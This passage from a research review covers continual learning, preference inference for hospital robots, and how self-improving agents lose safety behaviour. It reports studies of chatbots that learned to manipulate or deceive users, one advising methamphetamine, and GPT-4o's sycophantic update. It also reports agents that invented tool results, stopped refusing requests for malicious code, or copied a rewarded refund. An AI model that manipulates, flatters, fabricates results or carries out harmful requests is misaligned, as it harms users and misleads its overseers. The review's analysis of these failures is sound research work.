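Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*, do without rewards and demonstrations from people. Their method, ESRL, is a variant of TTRL's voting:

1. Copy the current model as an anchor.
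2. Make 16 versions of the anchor by adding slight random noise to its weights.
3. Have each version answer the question once, and treat the most common answer as correct.
4. Skip the question if all 16 agree or if no answer gets two votes.
5. Train the main model towards the majority answers and away from the others.
6. Replace the anchor after every ten questions.

The team trained each model separately on mathematics, general knowledge and medicine, with three tests per subject. The table gives average scores in percent. ECHO and EVOL-RL are other variants of voting, and ES uses the noisy versions to update the weights directly. The SFT baseline trains the model to imitate its own pseudo-labelled answers.

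| Model | Untrained | SFT | ES | TTRL | ECHO | EVOL-RL | ESRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.1 | 26.4 | 29.5 | 31.7 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 40.7 | 49.9 | 54.8 | 55.1 | 53.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 58.2 | 59.5 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 31.1 | 17.6 | 30.8 | 35.5 | 36.0 | 34.3 | 38.3 |

ESRL raised Qwen3-8B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 90.5% to 100%, while no other method got above 92.5%. This result needs an independent check. The SFT baseline also used a learning rate five times ESRL's, which may explain some of its poor results.

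In a comparison of loss functions, Qwen3-4B was trained only on mathematics. Its average on the six tests in other subjects was 60.9% before training, 61.0% after training with ESRL, and 57.8% after training with a GRPO-style loss.

For the longer test of forgetting, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics, then general knowledge, then medicine. ESRL's mathematics score fell more slowly than the baselines' after training moved on to the other subjects, and ESRL finished ahead in all three. The paper reports a lead of up to 90%, but this is a relative figure, and the scores appear only in a plot. The test used only the smallest model and one order of subjects, and none of the baselines was designed to prevent forgetting.

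The mathematics score had already fallen from a peak of around 45% to 27% during the mathematics stage. Nobody could have known to stop training at the peak without the correct answers. The 16 versions are also close copies of one model, so if that model confidently answers 18 to the question about cups of water, they probably will too.

### How an average hides a lost skill

Suppose engineers test the robot on 10,000 simulated deliveries, and in five of them a patient falls in front of it and it has to stop at once. Before an update, the robot succeeds in 9,500 deliveries, including all five emergencies. After the update, it succeeds in 9,600 ordinary deliveries and none of the emergencies. Its success rate has risen from 95% to 96%, even though it no longer stops for a falling patient.

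Real averages hide losses in the same way. In the science experiment with SFT, the average score on the older tests fell by 12 points, but the score for following instructions fell by 39, from 74.3% to 35.3%, while the score for common-sense reasoning improved. *CapTrack* (2026) reports that models with almost no change in their average often became much less robust, or much less consistent over long conversations. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), after a model was trained on medical questions, 3.56% of its answers on four other tests changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, a net gain of 0.05 points.

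Some of those lost answers may only have been lucky guesses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) estimates the share of answers that would switch from right to wrong by chance. If a is the accuracy before training, b the accuracy after it and k the number of options, the share is

(1 − a)/(k − 1) · (1 − b)

With four options and an accuracy of 70% both times, this is 3%. Comparing individual answers before and after an update is still much better than comparing averages, but a few changed answers don't prove that a skill has been lost.

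These remedies can also fail to protect a rare skill. If five in 10,000 recordings show an emergency, a random sample of 200 has only about a 10% chance of including one, so elastic weight consolidation based on that sample could leave the stopping behaviour almost unprotected. A small replay store may also contain no emergencies unless engineers deliberately add them. Continual backpropagation might even reset the units involved in stopping, because they are rarely active. Learning from the robot's own deliveries doesn't protect the skill either, since hardly any of them involve an emergency.

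A hospital can protect part of a robot's safety behaviour by keeping it out of the network. For example, a bumper switch that cuts power to the motors will still work after any update to the weights. But recognising that a patient is about to fall, before the robot touches them, depends on weights that training can change.

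## Inferring what a patient wants from behaviour

A robot can keep every skill it has learned and still do the wrong thing for a particular patient. Its planner needs a goal, and patients rarely state one for each delivery. Preference inference estimates the goal from what people do. Researchers call such evidence implicit feedback, as opposed to a rating or an instruction. The method assumes that behaviour at least roughly reflects wants, and it has three steps:

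1. List some hypotheses about what the person wants.
2. For each hypothesis, calculate how probable the observed behaviour would be if it were true.
3. Raise the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the behaviour well, and lower the rest.

Suppose a patient turns his head away when the hospital robot approaches from the left. He does this with probability 0.6 if he dislikes the approach and 0.3 if he doesn't, since people also turn to look at a clock or ease a stiff neck. Bayes' rule gives the update:

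new odds = old odds × P(turns away | dislikes it) / P(turns away | doesn't)

Each turn doubles the odds that the patient dislikes the approach (0.6/0.3 = 2). If the robot starts from even odds, the probability rises to 0.67 after one turn, 0.80 after two and 0.89 after three.

The probability of 0.89 is right only if the three observations are independent. Perhaps the robot bumped the bed on its first visit and set off a pain that kept the patient facing the wall all morning. He would then have been turned away on the second and third visits whatever he thought of the robot, so the three observations count as one and the probability is 0.67. If the pain began before the robot arrived and fully explains the first turn too, the robot has learned nothing and the probability should stay at 0.50.

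A different kind of visit might separate these cases, but more visits of the same kind won't. If the robot comes from the right and the patient greets it cheerfully while still facing the wall, the left-hand approach probably wasn't the problem.

The probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 also have to be estimated. To find out how often contented patients turn away, somebody must have asked patients whether they were content. Inference that needs no labels on one ward may therefore depend on labels from another, and the probabilities could be wrong for older or sicker people.

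### What the person is able to do

Inverse reinforcement learning calculates such probabilities from a model of how people choose. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour, whereas the inverse version starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. A common model gives the probability that a person with reward function r chooses option x as

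P(x | r) = e^(β·r(x)) / Σ e^(β·r(x′))

The sum runs over every option x′ the person could have chosen. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a very large β the person always picks the best option.

Inferring what someone wants depends as much on the options they had as on the reward. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright. The person finds the controls so awkward that even their best attempt spills three quarters of the cup. The robot has to decide whether the person wants the coffee kept in the cup or spilled.

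Suppose the reward is the share of coffee kept under the first hypothesis and the share spilled under the second, with β = 4 and both hypotheses equally likely at the start. One robot assumes the person could have spilled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Another correctly assumes that only 75% and 100% were possible.

| Spills the robot thinks possible | Probability of "wants it spilled" after one attempt | After three attempts |
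|---|---|---|
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 75%, 100% | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Both robots saw the same attempts. The first one mistakes an inability for a wish, and further evidence only makes it more certain.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that this asymmetry holds generally, under the simplifying assumption that people always choose the best option open to them. A robot that overestimates what a person can do may become certain of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates it will at worst learn nothing. They therefore have the robot compare each attempt only with noisier or simpler versions of that attempt. Waiting for people to reveal their limits would take too long, because people who are trying to teach avoid their worst options. With two options and β = 5, there is at most a 29% chance of seeing the worse one in 50 attempts.

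This approach suits frail users, but it can mistake a deliberate choice for a failed attempt. A patient may raise the bed only halfway because sitting fully upright hurts. A robot that assumes the patient was trying to sit upright could raise the bed further. The method also isn't label-free, because the person deliberately gives the demonstrations as lessons.

### Beliefs and habits

Even a perfect list of options wouldn't settle what a person wants, because people act on what they believe. Let w be how much a patient wants a drink, q the probability he gives to having an operation that day, and c the harm he thinks drinking would do in that case. He refuses the cup when

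w < q · c

A thirsty patient with w = 5, q = 0.1 and c = 100 refuses water, because 5 is less than 0.1 × 100 = 10. A patient who dislikes water, with w = −1 and no operation in mind, also refuses. The robot sees the same refusal in both cases. If the first patient's operation was cancelled an hour ago, someone needs to tell him, but a robot that has concluded he dislikes water will just stop offering it.

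Habit causes an error that is harder to notice. A patient who sends the robot away at seven every morning may be used to having tea at eight, and might like water at seven if he tried it. A robot that predicts another refusal will be right every day. Its accuracy is evidence that it has learned his routine, which may differ from what he would prefer.

### When the patient does nothing

A lack of reaction also looks like evidence. In the first example, the probability of not turning away is 0.4 for a patient who dislikes the approach and 0.7 for one who doesn't mind it. Each visit without a reaction multiplies the odds of dislike by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. After ten such visits, the robot puts the probability that the patient doesn't mind at 99.6%.

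If the patient was sedated the whole time, he would have lain still on every visit under either hypothesis, so the correct multiplier is 1 and the probability should stay at 0.50. The same is true of a patient who can't move his neck, and partly true of one who doesn't want to be a nuisance. This calculation therefore leads to the most unwarranted confidence about the patients who are least able to object.

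More accurate probabilities would correct the robot's calculations, but a patient's silence would still not be consent. Consent is a decision that a person makes and communicates after understanding what will happen. Even a good forecast that a patient won't mind being touched is the robot's estimate, not the patient's decision. If engineers reward the robot for visits without objections, it could learn to arrive when patients are asleep.

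### Watching people choose

Few studies have tested preference inference with real people who give no explicit feedback. Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) came close to this in *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*. They studied prehabilitation, here exercises meant to prevent repetitive strain injury. Four healthy participants aged 20 to 24, mostly students, met a wheeled robot with a screen about twice a day for one working week. The robot showed them advice from a physical therapist, and they chose freely among 16 exercises for different parts of the body. The system recorded which exercises they chose, for how long, and whether they stood.

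The difficulty was to separate a person's own taste from the influence of that day's advice. The study models the reward behind the choices in session i as

ωᵢ = θ + kᵢ · Rᵢ

Here Rᵢ, which the system knows beforehand, is the reward for following the advice. kᵢ measures how much the person cares about the advice, and θ represents the preferences that stay the same from session to session. The algorithm looks for simple values of θ and kᵢ under which the person's actual choices score clearly higher than the alternatives. For example, it inferred that one participant liked to stand and favoured back exercises.

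The algorithm's predictions of how participants would spend their next session improved as it processed more sessions. Woodworth and colleagues also report that θ settled within about six rounds of calculation, but they measured this against the algorithm's own final estimate, so it shows only that the calculation converges. They say they could not feasibly obtain participants' true preferences, and they acknowledge that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a participant who did back exercises may have liked them or may have had a sore back that week.

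Maroto-Gómez, Malfaz and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Activity Selection in Assistive Social Robots*, had participants' own ratings as a basis for comparison. Before the experiment, 24 university students rated 15 activities, such as watching sports videos or listening to Latin music, from 0 to 5. Each then spent at least five 20-minute sessions with Mini, a desktop robot intended for older adults. The students were in three groups of eight. Mini learned from behaviour in the first group, from ratings in the second, and from both in the third.

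The behaviour score for an activity was

r = 2·US + 2·AR + ET

US is 1 if the student picked the activity and 0 if Mini did. AR is 1 if the student let it finish, and ET is 1 if it lasted about as long as it did for other people. Mini then moved its estimate for that activity halfway towards r. All the estimates started at 5, so if Mini played Latin music and the student listened to the end, r was 3 and the estimate fell to 4, whether the student loved the music or sat through it to be polite.

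The table compares Mini's final estimates with the original survey. A correlation of 1 would mean that the activities rank in the same order in both.

| What Mini learned from | Correlation | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.18 | 1.66 |
| Ratings only | 0.57 | 1.36 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Only the first row is label-free, and its result is by far the weakest. The combined method did best even though Mini asked for a rating after only about half of the activities. Some of its lead may come from having more data, since the combined group averaged 9.5 activities per session, against 5.9 with ratings and 6.9 with behaviour. Maroto-Gómez and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the kind of feedback didn't affect how many activities people did. With eight students in each group, differences between the students could also have affected the results.

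The score was also crude, so a better reading of behaviour might succeed where it failed. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024) infer, without asking, how much a person minds spills, accidental contact and strong force during feeding, drinking and bathing. But they tested this on simulated users trained to act in line with their preferences, which a confused or exhausted patient may not do.

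*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) infers what help a user wants from how the user divides tasks with a robot. The system uses a model that handles images and text to estimate how physically and mentally demanding each task is. It treats tasks the user does alone as examples of unwanted help, and tasks the user hands to the robot as examples of wanted help. When a request is vague, the system scores each possible task on how well it fits the situation and how well it fits the pattern of past requests, then multiplies the two scores. If a receptionist usually asks for help with jobs that involve walking, the robot may respond to "assist the student" by offering to escort the student to the washroom.

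The user states requests but never rates anything. The method is again weak where incapacity or ignorance limits what patients request. A patient who strains to reach her own glass every day may not know that the robot could pass it. If fetching the glass scores 0.9 for fit with the situation but only 0.2 for fit with her past requests, the product is 0.18, and it loses to a less relevant task that scores 0.5 and 0.8, for a product of 0.40. The system does at least suggest the task to the user before acting.

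### Asking people

Two recent projects rely on asking people what they want, so neither is label-free. They are useful for comparison because they show how much a few questions can achieve and how to limit the damage from a wrong answer.

In *Coloring Between the Lines*, Silver, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) built a feeding robot that treats each decision as a set of constraints. Engineers write the fixed ones, such as avoiding collisions and staying within the arm's reach. Many plans usually satisfy all the fixed constraints, and the robot learns about the user only so that it can choose among those plans. It learns which sauce the user likes, what signal means "ready for a bite" and how much the arm may block their view.

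Within these limits, the robot can also experiment by choosing the plan it is most uncertain about, because it will learn the most from the user's reaction. In a simulated book-fetching task, it knew that the user had enjoyed *1984*, so it tried *The Double Helix* and found out that the user disliked non-fiction.

Sixty people planned five imaginary meals with the system on a website and answered questions after each. From the second meal on, they significantly preferred its choices to those of a version that didn't learn. One more participant planned four meals online and had the fifth with the real robot, which moved a newly added drink so that reaching for it wouldn't block the view.

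On the hospital ward, "no drinks for anyone on the fasting list" would be a fixed constraint, while the agent could learn which side of the bed the patient prefers. A wrong inference about the patient would make them less comfortable but would not lead to a cancelled operation. As Silver and colleagues point out, this protection is only as good as the constraints engineers write. It would fail if the fasting list were out of date.

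In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis to watch videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and comment in their own words, by speaking or typing. A language model sorted each comment using a standard framework from occupational therapy, then wrote simple yes-or-no rules for the robot's speed, its distance from the person and how often it announces what it is doing. The framework matters because a comment such as "too fast" might mean that the person can't move out of the way in time, or that the robot frightens them.

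The comments took an average of 6 minutes and 16 seconds. Comparing pairs of settings, a more traditional method, would have required 153 comparisons, and participants had completed about 41 when the team stopped them after half an hour. An ordinary questionnaire took just over four minutes and was about as easy as commenting, so commenting has a clear advantage only over the pairwise method. Participants and three occupational therapists judged the resulting rules favourably.

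Nobody in the study met the robot, and a person operated its arm remotely in the videos. The rules also stay fixed once written, and the therapists noted that the system wouldn't, for instance, make fewer announcements as someone got used to the robot. Six minutes of comments may still be more useful than weeks of observation for a person whose paralysis prevents most of the behaviour a robot could observe.

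### Robots already in hospitals

The four studies with people tested students, website visitors and adults with paralysis who watched videos. None tested a learning robot at a hospital bedside, and the robots now working in hospitals don't provide the missing evidence. Accounts of Moxi mention building layouts, fleet data and learning from the humans it meets, but none reports a measured change in how the robot behaves towards an individual patient.

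A hospital told that a robot "learns from use" could ask what changed after the last thousand deliveries: the map, the schedule, the weights, or a setting that staff entered. The answer is also relevant to medical device rules.

### Learning from corrections

Software assistants get much richer evidence, because people correct the assistants' work all day. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people for *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, and each person completed 20 tasks with an agent. Half wrote abstracts for research papers and half made charts. They could send messages, edit the agent's work directly, change its plan, and correct a list of criteria that a language model wrote based on their behaviour.

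For a third of the participants, the agent turned all this into written notes and procedures. For another third it changed its weights, using a method called direct preference optimisation, and for the rest it didn't adapt. The weight update compares the agent's first attempt, y₁, with a condensed version of the work that led to the final result, y₂:

L = −ln σ( β · [ ln(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)) − ln(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) ] )

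π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability before the update. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β here controls how far the model may move. The loss falls when the model makes the corrected work more likely relative to its own first attempt. The user never has to say that the second is better, because the corrections imply it.

The figures are the percentages of criteria the agent met by itself, without and with what it had learned from that person's earlier tasks.

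| What changed | Work | The 20 tasks | 30 further tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Abstracts | 81.7 → 85.4 | 90.2 → 93.5 |
| Notes | Charts | 77.0 → 86.9 | 89.9 → 92.1 |
| Weights | Abstracts | 82.8 → 86.5 | 88.0 → 93.0 |
| Weights | Charts | 69.0 → 81.1 | 86.2 → 91.2 |

The abstract reports relative gains of 4.5% to 20.9%, but the largest doesn't match the published scores, which rise from 69.0 to 81.1, a gain of 17.5%. The criteria came from the same people's sessions, and a language model did most of the writing. The scores therefore measure how well the agent met written criteria, which may differ from how much the users liked the finished work.

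People stated criteria and could mark results as passed or failed, so this is not label-free learning. Still, one comparison suggests that actions carry information that messages leave out. The score for charts rose from 66.4% to 68.0% with notes based on messages alone, and to 75.6% with notes based on everything people did. Some of those actions were edits to the criteria, so the extra gain isn't purely from behaviour.

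In the abstracts, the agents learned over 70% of what people wanted in surface form and terminology, but only 42% to 43% of what they wanted in framing the problem and fitting the context. A robot might likewise learn quickly where a patient likes the cup, but take far longer to learn when the patient would rather be left alone.

### Changing the person

All these methods assume that what a person wants is fixed, and try to infer it. But an agent that acts on people can also change what they want. If its score depends on their satisfaction, changing their wants may be an easier way to raise the score than meeting them.

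*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, sets this out formally. In a simplified version, the agent's total score is

Σₜ R(θₜ, aₜ)

where aₜ is its action on day t and θₜ stands for the person's preferences that day. The catch is that θₜ₊₁ can depend on aₜ.

Suppose a patient likes a nurse to bring his water and stay for a chat. He rates a robot's deliveries 3 out of 10 each day, for a total of 30 over ten days. The robot could instead spend the first two days discouraging him from calling the nurses by mentioning how busy they are. He rates those two days 1 each, but then expects less company and rates the same deliveries 7, for a total of 2 + 8 × 7 = 58. By his original preferences, the total is only 2 + 8 × 3 = 26.

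A robot trained on the ratings as they arrive would learn to discourage him, even without any concept of manipulation. Scoring it by his original preferences avoids that, but would also penalise a good physiotherapist who persuades a reluctant patient to get up after a hip operation, though the patient may be glad of it a week later. Scoring by the patient's final preferences would allow this persuasion, along with any other pressure that leaves people content in the end. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what the agent should aim for and find that each one either leaves room for undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious.

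*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that language-model chatbots trained by reinforcement learning on approval from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate or deceive the users who rewarded this behaviour. One chatbot, acting as a therapist, advised a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

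When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. Spot checks can easily miss this, because a random sample of 20 users has a 67% chance of containing no susceptible ones. Further safety training and filtering the training data with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Since the users were simulated, the experiments don't show how often real people would reward manipulation, but a hospital has good reason to expect more than 2% of its patients to be vulnerable.

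A milder failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because it made several changes at once, its account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

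Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are explicit feedback, so this wasn't label-free learning either, and the flattery may have won approval without changing anyone's preferences. The case is still a warning about learning from reactions, because the usual tests didn't catch the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and trial users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

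ChatGPT's users could stop using it, but a patient who relies on a robot for water has a reason to seem pleased with it even when he isn't. A robot that learns from his smile can't distinguish politeness from satisfaction.

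## How safeguards weaken as an agent changes itself

The same updates that make an agent better at its job can also make it worse at refusing to do harm. Suppose a visitor asks the hospital robot to fetch tablets from the medicine store. On its first day, the robot declines because its maker trained it to. After a month of learning from successful deliveries, it is quicker on every ward, but it also fetches the tablets, even though nobody tampered with it or taught it to obey visitors.

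This is an example of misevolution, which is unintended and harmful self-improvement. In experiments presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Shao and colleagues looked for it in agents' weights, memory, tools and workflow. In most of the experiments, they gave an agent harmful requests before and after it had changed.

These tests use three measures. The safe rate is the share of responses that a judge considers harmless. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the agent declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the agent carries out, even if the "attack" is only a plain request. The refusal and attack success rates need not add up to 100%, because an agent can also try to carry out a harmful request and fail.

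### Weights

Shao and colleagues first tested models trained with Absolute Zero, in which a model writes and solves its own programming puzzles. HarmBench, SALAD-Bench and HEx-PHI are collections of harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen contains 160 requests for malicious programs. The figures are percentages before and after self-training, and a higher percentage indicates a safer model.

| Starting model | HarmBench, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | HEx-PHI, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
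|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 75.4 → 69.2 | 59.0 → 56.3 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 78.2 → 70.8 | 70.3 → 58.7 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every score fell, and the smaller coder model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests for malicious programs to refusing one. To see when the damage happened, the team trained two of the models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. The safe rate fell gradually, and no single update caused the decline.

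These models had little safety training to lose, since Absolute Zero starts from models that have not yet learned to act as assistants. Even before self-training, the coder models wrote something in response to two thirds of the requests for malicious programs. AgentGen trains a model on planning tasks in environments that a language model invents. It is a better test in this respect because it started from Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions and refuse some of them. The model's safe rate on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 test cases for agents, also fell after this training.

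SEAgent, which learns to use unfamiliar software by practising on it, also became less safe. In a test of 140 risky computer tasks, scored by fixed rules, it completed the unsafe action in 39.5% of cases before training and 55.3% after. When a user asked for a horrific picture to be put into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media, the original agent refused, but the trained one opened an image editor and started the task.

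Some of the rise may reflect greater skill. On fake websites built to steal information, unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, which Shao and colleagues describe as a complete loss of risk awareness. (The two percentages can't come from the same number of cases, because 18.2% is two out of eleven and no number out of eleven gives 71.4%.) In the paper's printed example, however, the original agent clicked on the text box and then failed at the task, so it never reached the dangerous button that the trained agent was competent enough to press. This distinction affects the choice of remedy. If a hospital robot was safe only because it couldn't open the medicine store, engineers can't make it safe again by restoring its earlier caution, because it had none.

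### Memory

The largest fall in refusals occurred in SE-Agent (unrelated to SEAgent), a coding agent whose weights never changed. It uses Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model with strong safety training. SE-Agent worked on 50 real software faults for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The share it repaired rose from 46% to 60%.

With those strategies in its input, the agent refused 87 of the 160 RedCode-Gen requests (54.4%), down from 159 (99.4%), and successful attacks rose from one (0.6%) to 33 (20.6%). In the other 40 cases, the agent presumably wrote code that was too incomplete or irrelevant to count as a successful attack.

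The refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points and ended above one half. Shao and colleagues call this a 45% reduction in refusals, which is easy to misread as a fall to 45%.

A weakness of the test is that the fall combines the effect of the memories with the effect of longer, more insistent instructions. Before the change, the instructions only told the model that it was a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, they also told it to use the strategies and memories to complete its task.

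A second set of memory tests covered agents that copy whatever earned good ratings. The team wrote 40 cases by hand, spanning sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case included three past successes, three past failures and a new request. In one medical case, the memory showed that users liked being reassured, while sending them to an emergency department succeeded 1% of the time. The new user had been shot in the chest, and an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

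Across seven models, agents with such memories acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, while agents without them never did. The rate varied widely between models. In one run that people also marked, the judge model counted 14 unsafe responses out of 40 for GPT-5 and 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shao and colleagues suggest that high-stakes subjects trigger a model's safety training more strongly. Claude Sonnet 4's results in finance fit this explanation, since it made no unsafe choices there, compared with ten out of ten in customer service. GPT-5's results don't fit it well, because it failed six of the medical cases and none of the sales cases.

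The hand-written cases are good evidence that a bad memory can override a model's judgement, but they don't measure how often an agent would build up such a memory by itself. To study this, the team simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, with language models playing both the customers and the agent. Every ten rounds, they tested the agent on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had refunded an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to offer refunds to customers who hadn't asked for one.

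One rewarded mistake is a plausible cause, and it would explain why memory can fail abruptly while weights drift gradually. But this explanation comes from reading the logs of one simulated agent. A stronger test would restart the agent at round 50, remove the refund from its memory and see whether the failure still happened. *SEABench* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for long-running agents with fixed weights, similarly argues that earlier comparisons of agents before and after self-improvement don't establish which failures the self-improvement caused.

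The simulated customers may also have encouraged bad behaviour. The paper's appendix includes instructions for one rating model to give high marks only if a seller lies about a drone's faults. It isn't clear whether the refund experiment used these instructions. If it used similar ones, the agent learned from simulated customers that were instructed to reward misconduct.

Memory can make other problems slightly worse. When Shao and colleagues gave agents broken tools, the agents often invented a result instead of reporting the fault. Adding a store of past plans raised the number of invented results from 19 to 22 out of 30 cases for Qwen3-Coder-480B, and from 18 to 21 for GPT-4.1. Three extra cases per model are weak evidence, although the number rose for both models.

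### Tools and workflow

An agent that writes its own tools can carry an unsafe assumption from one task to the next. In the tool experiment, each agent got two similar tasks. The first was harmless, such as unpacking a compressed archive, and the agent could save the program it wrote. The second contained a trap, such as an archive with a file path that leads outside the intended folder. If the agent reused its program without checking the path, unpacking the archive could overwrite a system file.

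The team ran 25 such pairs with eight models. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In a little over half of those failures the saved program was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound program without the necessary checks. GPT-4o did worst, with 19 failures (76%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 14. The figure of "over 76%" in the paper's introduction corresponds to GPT-4o's result, not the average.

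In a separate example of how safeguards could weaken, an agent wrote a tool to anonymise customer records by deleting names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on a hospital's medical records, which also contained postcodes, ages and departments. Together, those details can identify a patient even without a name.

The 65.5% figure measures unsafe code, and it isn't clear how much of that code resulted from self-improvement. The experiment doesn't include agents that write a new program for the second task, and such agents might have made many of the same mistakes. The agents were also told that creating helpful tools would earn a reward.

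The workflow experiment did compare an agent before and after the change. AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise calls to a language model, spent 20 rounds improving a coding agent built on Qwen2.5-72B. The agent wrote a single answer at first, but by the end it made three separate attempts and chose among them in a final step. Its score on ordinary programming problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. On RedCode-Gen, its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

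Nothing in the new workflow looks dangerous, but a little arithmetic shows how it could remove refusals. Suppose each attempt refuses with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the final step prefers any program to a refusal. The agent then refuses only if all three attempts do:

0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363 ≈ 0.048

That gives a refusal rate of 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. The real attempts are surely not independent, so the match is partly luck. The final step can also make the result more harmful. In one case, two attempts only simulated contact with a criminal's server, while a third contained working code for receiving commands and sending spam. The final step selected the third because it followed the request most fully.

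Shao and colleagues report that refusals fell by 84.6% relative to the starting rate with the new workflow. That is a fall of 30.7 percentage points, smaller than the 45-point fall for SE-Agent's memory. When they gave the same Qwen2.5-72B model a memory instead of a new workflow, refusals fell by 34.4 points, from 46.3% to 11.9%. They conclude that the model is more vulnerable to changes in workflow, but that holds only for attack success, which rose by 28.7 points with the new workflow and 21.9 with memory. The starting refusal rates also differed by ten points, although the weights were the same, so the set-up alone makes a considerable difference.

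Language models did most of the marking in these experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the tool tests and the hand-written memory cases, and it was also one of the models under test. Doctoral students with expertise in safety checked some of its work. In one run of the memory cases, they disagreed with it on at most two of the 40 responses for each model. In the tool tests, they checked its verdicts on two models, and Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) was 0.72 for one and 0.82 for the other. These checks support Gemini's verdicts, but the students didn't check the RedCode-Gen refusals, which GPT-4o marked.

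### Why harmless practice weakens refusals

The self-improvement formula rewards an agent according to a score u(τ, r), which in these experiments measures success at the task. A refusal scores zero, or no more than a wrong answer. This is the right way to score refusals if every practice task is harmless, since an agent that refuses to solve a programming puzzle deserves no reward.

The trouble is that practice on harmless tasks never tests whether the agent still refuses harmful ones, so refusals can fade just as the robot's gap for wheelchairs did. A simplified example shows how. Let the probability that the robot acts on a request be

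P(act) = σ(b − h)

where b is its general readiness to act, h is how dangerous the request seems, and σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At first b = 1. The robot acts on 73% of harmless requests (h = 0) and 12% of dangerous ones (h = 3). Practice on harmless deliveries rewards action and raises b to 3. The robot now acts on 95% of harmless requests, a clear improvement, and on 50% of dangerous ones. It recognises danger exactly as well as before, because h hasn't changed.

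An agent with memory can also copy a past success without regard to its context, as the robot did with the lesson about bringing water. The service agent's refund earned a high rating from one customer, and the record of it made refunds seem right for every customer. Shao and colleagues suggest that agents trust their own past experience too much, just as they trust programs they find online. They also suspect that safety training changes a model only superficially, so later learning easily erodes it. The experiments only partly test these hypotheses.

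One experiment rules out harmful training data as the cause of the decline in safety. Shao and colleagues inspected the puzzles and solutions that Absolute Zero had produced and found no harmful content. They then trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions. The coder model's safe rate on HarmBench was 70.5% before training, 63.5% after the original reinforcement learning and 52.3% after imitation. Training on harmless examples was enough to make the model less safe, and the training method affected how much. This agrees with the finding that imitation causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that the pressure to optimise may be a primary cause, but they changed the training method without varying the pressure separately.

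*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues, from experiments and a mathematical analysis, that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can improve reasoning without weakening safety. This doesn't always hold, because Absolute Zero also uses checkable rewards and its models became less safe. Both results could still be right, since Absolute Zero also rewards a model for inventing tasks and starts from models with little safety training, and either difference might matter. The disagreement is a reason to test each training run instead of assuming that a reliable reward makes it safe.

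### A second study, with seven models

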